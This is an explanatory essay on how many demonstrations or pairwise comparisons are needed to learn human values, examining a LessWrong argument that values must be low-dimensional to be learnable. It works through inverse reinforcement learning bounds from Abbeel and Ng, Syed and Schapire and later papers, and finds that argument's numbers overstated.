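# How many examples it takes to learn human values, and whether few dimensions make it feasible

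## The claim that values are learnable only if they have few dimensions

Value learning means inferring what a person or group wants from behaviour, choices or statements, so that a machine can act on it. GreaterWrong's *Value Learning* credits the idea to Daniel Dewey, who in 2011 proposed an artificial agent that weighs many possible sets of values by how likely each one is. Whether this can work depends partly on how many examples the machine needs. On 23 January 2026, a software engineer who posts as Gunnar_Zarncke published *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans want). Zarncke argues that machines can learn human values only because human motivation runs through a small number of narrow channels.

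Zarncke begins with a thought experiment in which human values are coherent, explicit, fairly stable under reflection and also high-dimensional, meaning that a great many separate considerations enter into them. Zarncke thinks aligning a machine with such values would be much harder, and perhaps impossible. The first premise is that evolution confined motivation to a few low-bandwidth channels, so that a tiny genetic change could adjust behaviour locally. The second concerns inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of features, the measurable properties of a situation on which the reward may depend. Using a formula from 2004, Zarncke calculates that a thousand dimensions would require roughly 200 times as many recorded runs of behaviour as ten. For the thousand,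 that comes to some 20 billion runs if the agent plans about a hundred steps ahead. Zarncke concludes that the inference may be feasible if values have few dimensions but is hopeless if they have many.

Zarncke spent a few hours on the question and is confident of the direction but not of the numbers. According to the post, even the smaller number of runs is large, and a wrong map of the channels "can still kill us". Zarncke also sketches a test to find the point where extra comparisons stop improving predictions of people's choices.

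Zarncke takes the inconsistency of human values as a symptom of something helpful: lossy compression, which discards detail to save space. Suppose a hundred considerations bear on how someone ought to drive, and the driver's brain reduces them to danger, hurry and comfort before choosing. Two situations that differ only in the discarded details will feel the same to the driver, and anyone who compares the driver's choices with the full list will find them inconsistent. But a learner trying to predict the driver has three quantities to track instead of a hundred. Inconsistency is more usually seen as an obstacle. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist whom Zarncke quotes, calls human values "inconsistent and dynamic" and concludes that nobody can ever program them into a machine.

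Compression would produce inconsistent choices, but so would tiredness or many real considerations that conflict, so inconsistency is weak evidence that values have few dimensions. One commenter under the post objected that coherence, explicitness and stability are not opposed to simplicity. This seems right. The thought experiment changes four properties at once, but the calculation uses only the number of dimensions. Values that were coherent and low-dimensional would presumably be easier to learn than the ones people have.

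### A driver as the running example

The formula comes from *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), a paper on learning by watching an expert. The paper uses highway driving as its example. A driver balances speed against a safe following distance, keeps away from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but they did not believe they could write down the exact weights of these things. It is easier to show a machine how to drive and let it work out the weights.

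A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment: where the cars are and how fast they are going. An *action* is something the driver can do next, such as steering into the left lane, and a *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state. A feature turns a state into a number between 0 and 1. Let d be the number of features on the list. The reward in state s is a weighted sum of them:

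R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w_d φ_d(s)

Here φᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, and the weight wᵢ is how much the driver cares about that feature. The *relevant features* are those with nonzero weight, and k is the number of relevant features.

A driver's values could be described by weights on three features: speed, distance to the car ahead, and being in the right lane. A cautious driver might have the weights 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. For this driver, going fast (0.9) and close behind another car (0.2), outside the right lane (0), scores 0.27 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.37. Going more slowly (0.6) with more room (0.8) in the right lane (1) scores 0.18 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.78. A driver in a hurry, with weights 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, prefers the first situation, which scores 0.74 to the second's 0.66.

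Driving goes on for many steps, so the learner needs a total of the rewards from all of them. The *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards, and the total is R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, a reward shrinks that much after a hundred steps. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), defines the goal of reinforcement learning by the same kind of sum, over a finite number of steps.

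Because the reward is a weighted sum, the expected total reward is also a weighted sum, w₁μ₁ + … + w_d μ_d, where μᵢ is the discounted total of feature i, averaged over many runs. Much of the theory depends on this equation, because it means that a learner that closely reproduces the driver's d feature totals will do about as well as the driver by the driver's own standard, whatever the weights are. Abbeel and Ng's method can therefore match the driver's performance without recovering the true weights, and they stress that it may never recover them.

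The number of examples therefore depends on the number of features, not the number of states, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) singles out as an advantage. *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Komanduru and Honorio, 2019) works with states directly instead of features, and the number of examples it requires grows roughly with the square of the number of states. One of Abbeel and Ng's test worlds had 16,384 states and 64 features, so using features can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

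Examples come in two main kinds. A *demonstration*, or trajectory, is one recorded run of the expert's behaviour, and m is the number of demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng recorded two-minute runs in their driving simulator, each with 1,200 states. In a *pairwise comparison*, the person only has to say which of two options is better, and n is the number of comparisons. In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), each data point consists of the features of both options and a 0 or 1 for the answer, which provides at most one bit of information.

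People don't answer such questions perfectly. The common Bradley–Terry model allows for this by setting the probability of choosing A over B to 1/(1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B)))), where R is the reward. The cautious driver above, for whom the two situations' rewards differ by 0.41, would choose the roomier one about 60% of the time.

*Sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. A *sufficient bound* is a number of examples that is certainly enough, though fewer may also do. A *lower bound* is a number below which no method can succeed in the worst case. The theorem in Abbeel and Ng gives a sufficient bound ("it suffices that" m reaches a certain size), but Zarncke mistakenly calls the same number "necessary". A sufficient bound can show that a task is feasible but not that it is infeasible, because a better method, or a tighter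 proof for the same method, might lower the number.

The "hopeless" half of Zarncke's conclusion would need a lower bound on the number of examples it takes to learn values with many features. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a lower bound for a related problem, in which an agent explores its surroundings without any reward and must afterwards be ready to act on whatever reward it receives. In the worst case, the number of samples this takes grows at least in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

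The driving example also covers much less than Zarncke wants to explain. *What is narrow value learning?* distinguishes narrow value learning, which aims at good behaviour in a limited domain, from ambitious value learning, which looks for the criteria by which people judge any situation. Nearly all work on inverse reinforcement learning is narrow. For highway driving, one can at least draft a list of features, but in situations that nobody has met yet, people may not even have developed the criteria that an ambitious learner is supposed to find.

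### Four meanings of "low-dimensional"

The word covers at least four different properties, and each can hold without the others.

In the 2004 theorem, "few dimensions" means *few known features*. The designer gives the learner a short list of features, so d is small. (Abbeel and Ng, and Zarncke after them, write k for the length of this list, but it corresponds to d because it counts every feature on the list, relevant or not.) This is a strong assumption. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) calls precise knowledge of the features unrealistic, and shows that Abbeel and Ng's method needs even the scales of the features to be right. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also weakens in proportion to the largest part of the reward that the features miss, so a list that omits pedestrians gives little assurance about a driver who cares a lot about them.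 A list with one feature for every pair of state and action can express any reward, but then d equals the number of pairs and grows with the size of the world.

*Sparsity* means that the list of d features may be long but only k of them matter, and the learner isn't told which. In Abbeel and Ng's test world, each of 64 regions of a grid had its own feature and a one-in-ten chance of carrying any reward, so about six features mattered. The algorithm learned from fewer demonstrations when it was given those features in advance. Finding the relevant features therefore takes extra data, but the amount can be modest. There are about 75 million ways to choose six features out of 64, and 27 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the right one if every answer is reliable and splits the remaining possibilities in half.

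*Shared rank* is a property of a population. If a thousand drivers each have their own weights on 15 features, there are 15,000 numbers to learn. But if every driver is a mixture of a cautious style and a hurried style, there are only 2,030, because each style has 15 weights and each driver has two mixing proportions. A new driver adds only two more. The number of styles is the rank, r.

Several recent methods rely on this idea to adapt reward models to individual users. A reward model is trained on human comparisons to score a language model's answers. *LoRe* (2025) puts every user's reward for every item into one table and assumes that the table has low rank, so a few comparisons from each user are enough to fill in the rest. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) and *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), a user's reward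 is a weighted sum of base reward functions that all users share, and users differ only in their weights.

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, assuming that values have few dimensions doesn't restrict what a single person's reward can be. Suppose that each of r channels is a weighted sum of the d features, and that the person's reward is a weighted sum of the channels. The reward is then still given by one list of d weights, which is a single direction in the space of features, and even one channel could produce any such list. A learner that watches only one person and doesn't know the channels beforehand therefore still has d weights to find.

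In the bottleneck argument, Zarncke describes a projection from many dimensions onto a few channels, then enters those channels into a formula whose dimensions are known features. That step is valid only if someone has already told the learner what the channels are, or if the learner can work them out from many people or tasks that share them. If the reward depended on the channels in a more complicated way than a weighted sum, one person's choices could reveal something about them, but the 2004 formula doesn't cover that case.

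The last meaning is *short description length*, where the values take few bits to write down given what the reader already knows. The following invented populations of drivers show how much the four meanings can differ.

| Drivers | Features on the list (d) | Relevant features per driver (k) | Shared rank (r) | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone mixes a cautious and a hurried style, and both styles use every feature | 15 | 15 | 2 | short |
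| Everyone cares about one feature only, and each feature has its devotees | 15 | 1 | 15 | short |
| Everyone wants to be near the centre line, and each of 10,000 patches of road is a feature | 10,000 | about 10,000 | 1 | short |
| Everyone wants to be happy, and happiness is the only feature | 1 | 1 | 1 | long |

The last row is realistic. A reward can have one dimension even when nobody knows how to write it down. For example, Abbeel and Ng remark in a footnote that the true reward in driving is perhaps "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but hard in practice to express as a function of the states.

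When alignment researchers call values complex, they usually mean that values take a long description to specify. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* defines the thesis as the claim that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. In *Complexity of value*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an exact specification of worthwhile happiness that takes up 1,000 bytes, and warns that a machine with 950 of them might achieve none of the value. On that illustrative figure, a learner that started from nothing could need 8,000 comparisons or more, one for each bit, which would be manageable. Yudkowsky worries that the examples a machine learns from may never contain the distinctions that would settle every byte, and that 50 ambiguous bytes could be enough to ruin the result.

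Yudkowsky and Zarncke can therefore both be right, since motivation might run through ten channels that each take a great deal of text to describe. Zarncke notes that Steven Byrnes, whose model of the brain is the basis for the idea of channels, speaks of thousands of lines of pseudocode in the brainstem's "steering system".

Comments under the post discussed the same distinction. One reader's evidence for low-dimensional values was that language models seem to represent something like general good and evil along one or a few internal directions. Another replied that a model probably has a direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending a single 16-bit number. The direction works because the rest of the model already contains the knowledge about elephants. The first reader accepted this and argued from model size instead. A model with eight billion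 parameters fits into eight gigabytes and contains a great deal of knowledge besides ethics, so a decent approximation of goodness must fit into less than that. This upper limit is very loose, since eight gigabytes are 64 billion bits.

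## Proofs about learning from demonstrations

Zarncke's figure of 20 billion demonstrations comes from a theorem with a short proof. A single step in the proof accounts for nearly all of the difference between the number of demonstrations required for ten features and for a thousand. Three years later, two other researchers found a way to avoid that step.

### Deriving the 2004 bound

Abbeel and Ng assume the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward between −1 and 1. They also assume the learner can compute the best policy for any list of weights. In practice, this means the learner knows how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, so only the driver's weights are unknown. The driver doesn't have to be perfect, because the learner only has to do about as well as the driver.

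As before, the driver's expected total reward is a weighted sum of feature totals, w₁μ₁ + … + w_d μ_d. If the learner finds a policy with totals ν₁ to ν_d, its expected reward differs from the driver's by w₁(ν₁ − μ₁) + … + w_d(ν_d − μ_d). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the length of the list of weights times the length of the list of differences, where the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. Weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 have a length of at most 1. So for all such weights, if the distance between the two lists of totals is at most ε, the learner does at most ε worse than the driver.

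The learner therefore needs the driver's d totals. It estimates them by recording m drives, adding up the discounted features in each one and taking the average. A single drive isn't enough because the traffic is different each time.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of m independent numbers between 0 and 1 is likely to be from the true mean. Multiplying each total by 1 − γ puts it in this range, because a feature that equals 1 at every step has the largest possible total, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). For the feature "in the right lane", the rescaled total is the discounted share of the time that the driver spends in the right lane, which was about 0.6 for a careful driver in Abbeel and Ng's simulator. The probability that the average of m rescaled totals misses the true mean by more than τ is at most 2e^(−2τ²m). With 1,000 drives and τ = 0.05, the exponent is −5 and the probability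 is at most about 1.3%.

All d averages have to be accurate at the same time. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several things goes wrong is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. The chance that any feature is off by more than τ is therefore at most 2d·e^(−2τ²m). With a thousand features and 1,000 drives, this bound is 13, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. About 2,400 drives bring the bound back down to 1.3%, since the exponent only has to grow by ln 1000, which is about 6.9. So far, going from one feature to a thousand has little more than doubled the number of drives needed.

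The expensive step is the next one. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the largest error among the d totals, whereas the argument about the learner's performance used the Euclidean distance, which combines all the errors. If each of d totals is off by at most a, the distance can be as large as √d · a. With a thousand features, that is about 32 times a. Abbeel and Ng set aside half of the tolerance for sampling error, so the distance may be at most ε/2 and each total may be off by at most ε/(2√d). On the rescaled totals this means τ = (1−γ)ε/(2√d). Since τ appears squared in Hoeffding's inequality, the √d becomes a factor of d in the number of drives. Putting this τ into the union bound and requiring a failure probability of at most δ gives the theorem:

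m ≥ 2d/(ε(1−γ))² · ln(2d/δ)

The search for a policy uses the other half of the tolerance. In each round, the algorithm finds the weights under which the driver beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the collection. Once no weights give the driver a lead of more than ε/2, some mixture of the collected policies has totals within ε/2 of the estimated ones. To carry out the mixture, the learner picks one of the policies at random before each drive and follows it throughout. Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to d ln d, but the extra rounds take only computing time and require no new recorded drives.

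The formula gives about 2,900 drives for the driver with three features (speed, distance and right lane), assuming a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 1 out of a possible 10, and 95% confidence.

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula because the proof doesn't require estimating anything about individual states. A drive yields d totals whether the world has sixteen states or sixteen thousand. Most states may appear in none of the recorded drives, but this doesn't matter as long as the averages are accurate.

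The number of states does affect other parts of the task. The learner must compute an optimal policy in every round, which takes longer in a larger world. It must also know how the world responds to its actions. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, the learner did not have to work this out from the demonstrations. A learner without that knowledge would need data about the world in addition to the m drives.

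### Where 21 billion comes from

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* puts ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 into the formula. With γ = 0.99, ten features need 20 million times ln 400, or about 120 million demonstrations. A thousand features need 2 billion times ln 40,000, or about 21 billion. With γ = 0.9, both numbers are a hundred times smaller: 1.2 million and 212 million. A thousand features need 177 times as many demonstrations as ten, which Zarncke rounds to 200. A factor of 100 comes from bounding the distance instead of the largest error, and the remaining factor of 1.77 comes from the logarithm.

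With a thousand features and γ = 0.99, the proof requires every feature total, which can be as large as 100, to be accurate to within 0.0016. That is like knowing the share of time a driver spends in the right lane to within 16 parts in a million.

Zarncke describes ε = 0.1 as a "10% tolerance of regret", where regret is how far the learner falls short. But ε is in the same units as the total reward, which can reach 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9, so an ε of 0.1 is 0.1% of the maximum at γ = 0.99 and 1% at γ = 0.9. A 10% tolerance would mean ε = 10 or ε = 1, respectively. In both cases ε(1−γ) is 0.1, and γ appears in the formula only through this product, so the length of the planning horizon doesn't affect the result. With a 10% tolerance, Abbeel and Ng's own bound gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten features and 2.1 million for a thousand.

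Whether 10% is good enough depends on how the designer defines the features. Suppose a collision feature has a weight of −0.5 and equals 1 only at the moment of impact. A crash then lowers the total reward by at most 0.5 out of 100, so a learner could crash many times in every drive without losing 10. If the feature stays at 1 after the impact, an early crash lowers the reward by nearly 50, and a learner within the tolerance of 10 can't have one on every drive. A strict tolerance can make sense where rare events matter, but the number of demonstrations grows with 1/ε², even for a driver with one feature.

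### Getting rid of the factor d

Since the 2004 theorem gives only a sufficient bound, the 21 billion could turn out to be far too high, and a later proof shows that it is. In 2007, two computer scientists at Princeton, Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, showed that the following number is enough to do at least as well as the expert, up to a tolerance of ε:

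m ≥ 2/(ε′(1−γ))² · ln(2d/δ)

Here ε′ is a third of ε if the learner makes no other errors, such as computing its policies only approximately. The factor d is gone, and the number of features appears only in the logarithm.

The saving comes from measuring the largest error instead of the distance. If the weights are positive and add up to 1, the error in the total reward is a weighted average of the errors in the feature totals, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If each of a thousand feature totals is off by at most 0.03, the total reward is also off by at most 0.03. Abbeel and Ng's proof allows for an error 32 times as large, which is impossible under their assumption about the weights.

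With Zarncke's settings and γ = 0.99, the new bound is about 108 million demonstrations for ten features and 191 million for a thousand. With a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the bound is about 10,800 demonstrations for ten features and 19,100 for a thousand.

| Proof | Tolerance | γ | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
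| Abbeel and Ng | 0.1 | 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |
| Syed and Schapire | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 million | 1.9 million |
| Syed and Schapire | 0.1 | 0.99 | 108 million | 191 million |
| Abbeel and Ng | 10% of maximum | either | 12,000 | 2.1 million |
| Syed and Schapire | 10% of maximum | either | 10,800 | 19,100 |

After corresponding with Abbeel, Syed and Schapire wrote that they believe the smaller number applies to the 2004 algorithm too, so they don't claim it as an advantage of their own. If they're right, the 21 billion figure comes from a loose step in a proof and has little to do with how hard it is to learn from a driver.

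The two papers describe the driver slightly differently. Syed and Schapire let features range from −1 to 1 and allow only positive weights, so they have to represent a dislike of a feature as a positive weight on its negative. Converting Abbeel and Ng's drivers to this form roughly doubles the number of features, but that number enters the formula only through a logarithm, so the 191 million rises only to 203 million.

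A recorded drive has to end, but at γ = 0.99 a learner can cut each one off after about 690 steps and lose at most another 0.1 of reward. Abbeel and Ng's simulator runs at ten steps per second, so each drive would last a little over a minute. Twenty-one billion drives would take about 46,000 years. The 19,100 drives in the last row of the table would take about 365 hours, or a year of driving for someone who drives an hour a day.

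Even this is probably an overestimate. Hoeffding's inequality covers even a driver who stays in the right lane for half of all drives and never enters it in the others. Most drivers are more consistent, so their averages converge after fewer drives. In Abbeel and Ng's simulator, the learner recognisably imitated a driving style from a single two-minute drive.

So if a learner already has the right list of features, and its driver satisfies the assumption about the weights, going from ten features to a thousand requires 77% more demonstrations. Zarncke's argument works only if that increase requires about 200 times as many. A million features would require only about three times as many demonstrations as ten.

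This result depends heavily on the assumption about the weights, however. For features such as speed and distance, which can all be high at the same time, the assumption does little more than fix the scale of the reward. It is much more restrictive for features that exclude one another. Suppose a road is divided into a thousand patches, each with its own feature, and a driver values half of the patches at 1 and the other half at −1. The reward still lies between −1 and 1, but the absolute values of the weights add up to 1,000, so every weight must be divided by 1,000 to meet the assumption. The tolerance must shrink by the same factor, which multiplies the number of demonstrations in Syed and Schapire's bound by a million. A more careful calculation for this case gives a number roughly proportional to the number of patches, which is far better than a million-fold increase but still much worse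 than logarithmic growth.

Learning values over a long list of features therefore takes few demonstrations if a fixed amount of concern is divided among the features, but many if each feature stands for a place in the world and every place can matter as much as every other. Zarncke's worry therefore partly holds, though the number of features alone doesn't determine how many demonstrations are needed.

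### Matching the driver without knowing what the driver wants

These numbers concern the learner's performance, not the weights, although Abbeel and Ng found that the weights for their simulated driving styles mostly made intuitive sense. The guarantee also holds only in the same world as the demonstrations and from the same kinds of starting point. That is enough for a car that only has to drive like its owner on the roads where it watched its owner drive.

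Syed and Schapire point out that a learner that matches the driver's totals will perform close to the driver's level, even when that level is poor. If the driver tailgates out of habit but would prefer to leave more room, the learner will tailgate too. This is a serious limitation for value learning, which aims to act on what people want even when their behaviour falls short of it.

Their remedy relies on the designer knowing whether more of each feature is good or bad, which is often the case. They set up a game in which the learner picks a policy and an opponent picks positive weights that make the learner do as badly as possible relative to the driver. For any fixed weights, the best available policy does at least as well as the driver. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a learner that can mix policies at random can therefore do at least as well as the driver even if it has to choose before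 the opponent, apart from estimation errors. If some policy beats the driver on every feature, the learner can do better than the driver without knowing the weights.

The algorithm begins with equal weights on all features and computes the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which this policy does poorly compared with the driver, and repeats the process with the new weights. At the end it mixes all the policies in equal shares. The number of rounds grows with ln d, compared with d ln d for the older algorithm.

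The method works even without a driver to learn from. The learner then looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable weights, which is conservative because it guards against every possible set of priorities. Knowing which features are good can therefore replace some of the demonstrations, or all of them if a cautious policy is good enough. But somebody still has to supply that knowledge, which is itself knowledge about values.

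### Recovering the reward itself

A learner that must act in new circumstances needs more than the driver's totals. How much time someone spends in each lane on dry roads doesn't determine how they would want a car to behave on ice. If the learner knew the reward, it could work out the best policy for the icy road. Most proofs about recovering rewards don't assume a short list of features, and their bounds on the number of examples depend on the number of states, S, and actions, A.

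In 2019, Komanduru and Honorio set a modest goal, to find some reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere would qualify, since every policy is optimal under it. To exclude it, they assume that under some reward the expert's action in each state beats every alternative by at least a fixed margin. The number of observations they prove sufficient then grows with S² ln(SA), for S states and A actions, and with one over the square of the margin. They use the observations to estimate how actions change the state, and assume the expert's policy is already known. As the margin shrinks towards zero, the number grows without limit. A tiny error in the estimates can then make it seem that only a reward of zero explains the expert's policy.

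Two years later, Komanduru and Honorio (2021) proved a bound in the other direction in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They constructed a family of very similar worlds. The same action is right in all of them, but a different reward explains why in each. By Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, no method can reliably tell these worlds apart without enough observations. The required number grows with S ln S, and with fewer observations every method picks the wrong world at least half of the time.

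The pessimistic half of Zarncke's argument depends on results of this kind, but this lower bound is too small to be a reason to call the task hopeless. For a thousand states, the formula gives about 800 observed steps. For the 16,384 states of Abbeel and Ng's grid, it gives about 20,000, as many as in 17 of their two-minute drives. The true requirement may be much higher, because the sufficient number from 2019 is far above this lower bound.

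Much larger lower bounds do exist for a stricter task. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* is about finding every reward that would make the expert's policy optimal, a collection known as the *feasible set*. Each reward in the estimated set has to lie within ε of some reward in the true set, at every state and for every action, and the other way round. Planning runs over a fixed number of steps, H. If the world follows the same rules at every step, the expected number of samples is at least

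H²SA/(512 ε²) · (½ ln(1/δ) + S/5)

For a thousand states, five actions, a hundred steps, ε = 0.1 and 99% confidence, the bound is about 2 billion samples. It rises to about 99 billion if the rules can change from step to step. These bounds are close to the best possible, because a simple method that samples every state and action equally often needs more samples by only logarithmic factors.

So a requirement in the billions can be real, but each of these samples is a test of an action rather than a demonstration. The learner chooses any state and action and observes where the action leads. The bound assumes the expert's policy is already known, so all 2 billion samples go toward learning the consequences of actions precisely enough to determine which rewards fit that policy. The formula has no term for the number of dimensions of the expert's values, so it can't show that having fewer would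 help.

The same paper gives an example in which a small estimation error greatly changes the feasible set when the reward depends only on the state, as it does in Abbeel and Ng's setting. The expert always takes an action that leads to the first of two outcomes with probability just above one half, and otherwise to the second. A learner that estimates this probability as just below one half may conclude that the expert prefers the second outcome. The true and estimated feasible sets then differ by at least 1, however small the error, with rewards ranging from −1 to 1.

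### Whether features help with recovery

Features removed the number of states from the problem of matching a driver. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) examines whether they can do the same for recovering the reward. It assumes that both the reward and the rules of the world are weighted sums of d known features. This is a much stronger assumption than Abbeel and Ng's, which concerns only the reward.

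Having few features isn't enough to make the feasible set, meaning all the rewards consistent with the expert's behavior, easy to learn. Even if the expert always acts the same way in a given state, and the learner can ask what the expert would do in any state, the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of states, S. The features constrain the reward and the world, but the learner still has to find out what the expert does in each state. When Lazzati and colleagues assume instead that the expert's policy is known, the dependence on S disappears.

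They then replace the feasible set with something easier to learn. In their example, a woman can eat a muffin, a cake or some bad vegetable soup. To her the muffin is worth 1, the cake 0.99 and the soup −1, so she always takes the muffin. A guess that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup −1 is nearly right, but the feasible set excludes it because under this reward she should have taken the cake. The set excludes this guess just as it excludes one that gives the muffin and the cake −1 and the soup 1.

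Lazzati and colleagues therefore score each candidate reward by subtracting the expert's total under that reward from the best achievable total, so a lower score means a better fit. The nearly right guess scores 0.01 and the absurd one scores 2. To compute the score, the learner estimates the expert's feature totals from demonstrations, much as Abbeel and Ng's learner does, and estimates the best achievable total by exploring the world itself.

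The number of demonstrations that suffices for this grows with H³d/ε², regardless of the number of states. The exploration takes further runs, and their number grows with d² but also doesn't depend on S. For this weaker kind of recovery, a short list of features helps roughly as Zarncke supposes, because the number of demonstrations in the bound is proportional to the length of the list. The bound again gives only a sufficient number, and Lazzati and colleagues say that nobody has a matching lower bound for worlds of this kind. They also consider their assumption about the rules of the world too strong for most real applications.

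A wrong reward can still score well. A guess that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1 also scores 0.01, the same as the nearly right guess, even though the woman hates the soup. She only ever eats muffins, so her behaviour doesn't show how she would rank the other two.

This becomes a practical problem when the muffins run out, because a machine would bring her cake under one of the two guesses and soup under the other. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study what a learner should do when it has to act in a new environment with only the old demonstrations. Many existing methods pick any reward that fits the demonstrations, which often fails in experiments. Others prepare for the worst reward that fits, but this can be too cautious and is hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead average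 over all the rewards that fit.

Averaging rewards requires deciding how much each one counts. Earlier work counted all rewards between −1 and 1 equally. Lazzati and Metelli show that this seemingly neutral choice makes some policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any demonstrations. They construct alternative weightings that treat all policies alike, and prove that the learner can then simply plan with the average reward, for which they derive an explicit formula. Their algorithm estimates this average from recorded demonstrations alone.

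Averaging makes the choice systematic, but it can't add information about the woman's tastes. If the record contains only muffins, any average that treats cake and soup alike will give them the same value, however long the record is.

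## Proofs about learning from comparisons

Comparisons can cover situations that a person never chooses to be in. Watching a woman choose muffins, however many times, can't show whether she would rather have cake or soup, but asking her once can. Each answer carries very little information, though, so one can prove a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed that grows with the number of things a person cares about.

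### One bit per answer

Each pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so n comparisons can produce 2ⁿ different records. A learner that relies only on the record can reach at most 2ⁿ different conclusions. Suppose a person's reward has ten weights, each with 100 possible values. There are 100¹⁰ such lists of weights, a number between 2⁶⁶ and 2⁶⁷, so the learner needs at least 67 comparisons to tell them all apart. A thousand weights require at least 6,644 comparisons, because each weight takes log₂ 100 bits (about 6.6) to specify and each answer provides at most one bit.

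Choosing each question based on the earlier answers doesn't help, because n answers can still lead to at most 2ⁿ different outcomes.

The number of comparisons therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of weights, which supports the direction of Zarncke's argument. But the totals are modest, since someone who answers a question every ten seconds could answer 67 in about eleven minutes and 6,644 in less than 19 hours.

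This is compatible with Syed and Schapire's bound for demonstrations, which grows only with the logarithm of d. A recorded drive gives a many-digit total for every feature, while a comparison gives a single bit. Their learner also doesn't have to find the weights.

### What noise costs

The figure of 67 comparisons assumes that people never give a wrong answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the cautious driver from the first example chooses the roomier situation only about 60% of the time. An answer that uncertain conveys at most 0.03 bits, so it takes about 34 answers to get one bit. If no comparison were clearer than this one, learning ten weights would take about 2,200 comparisons.

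Noise in a person's answers also lets the learner estimate the scale of the weights. If a person always picks the better option, doubling all the weights changes none of the answers, so the learner can find only their relative sizes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often a person chooses an option depends on how much better it is, and a 70% preference means that the rewards differ by about 0.85. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) points out that very lopsided comparisons are uninformative, because the learner can be nearly certain of the answer beforehand.

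A simple design shows how the error depends on the number of features. Suppose each comparison changes only one of the d features, by one unit, and the learner divides its n comparisons equally among the features. It then has n/d answers about each weight. When the answers are close to evenly split, the squared error of an estimated weight is about 4 divided by the number of answers, or 4d/n. With ten features and 1,000 comparisons, there are 100 answers per feature and a typical error of 0.2. With 1,000 features and the same number of comparisons, there is one answer per feature, so the learner can learn almost nothing about each weight.

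The learner needs 400 comparisons per feature to bring the typical error down to 0.1, which means 4,000 comparisons for ten features and 400,000 for a thousand. At ten seconds per comparison, that takes about 11 hours for ten features and 1,100 hours for a thousand.

Changing many features at once doesn't avoid this growth. The usual method, *maximum likelihood*, picks the weights that make the observed answers most probable. Error is usually measured as the squared mistake in the predicted difference between two options' rewards, averaged over the comparisons. Yao, He and Gastpar, in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, cite several earlier proofs that maximum likelihood has an error of order d/n, meaning d/n times some constant, and that no method can improve on this order in the worst case.

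The 2004 theorem on demonstrations could not give this kind of lower bound. If the person may care substantially about every feature, learning their values requires about 100 times as many comparisons for a thousand features as for ten. Collecting 400,000 comparisons would be a lot of work but not hopeless, especially if many people can share it.

### When only a few features matter

Someone choosing a phone may look at the price, the camera and the interface and ignore dozens of other attributes. Yao and colleagues prove that if only k of the d features have nonzero weights, the best achievable error after n comparisons falls from order d/n to order k·ln(d/k)/n. If ten of 2,048 features matter, k·ln(d/k) is about 53, compared with 2,048 for d. If the constants in the two formulas were the same, the learner would need about 39 times fewer comparisons for the same error.

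The logarithm comes from not knowing which features matter. There are about 3.5 × 10²⁶ ways to choose ten features out of 2,048, so identifying the right ten takes 88 bits. Fixing their weights to one part in 100 takes another 66 bits. By the counting argument, 155 perfectly reliable comparisons might be enough, whereas learning 2,048 arbitrary weights to the same precision would take at least 13,607.

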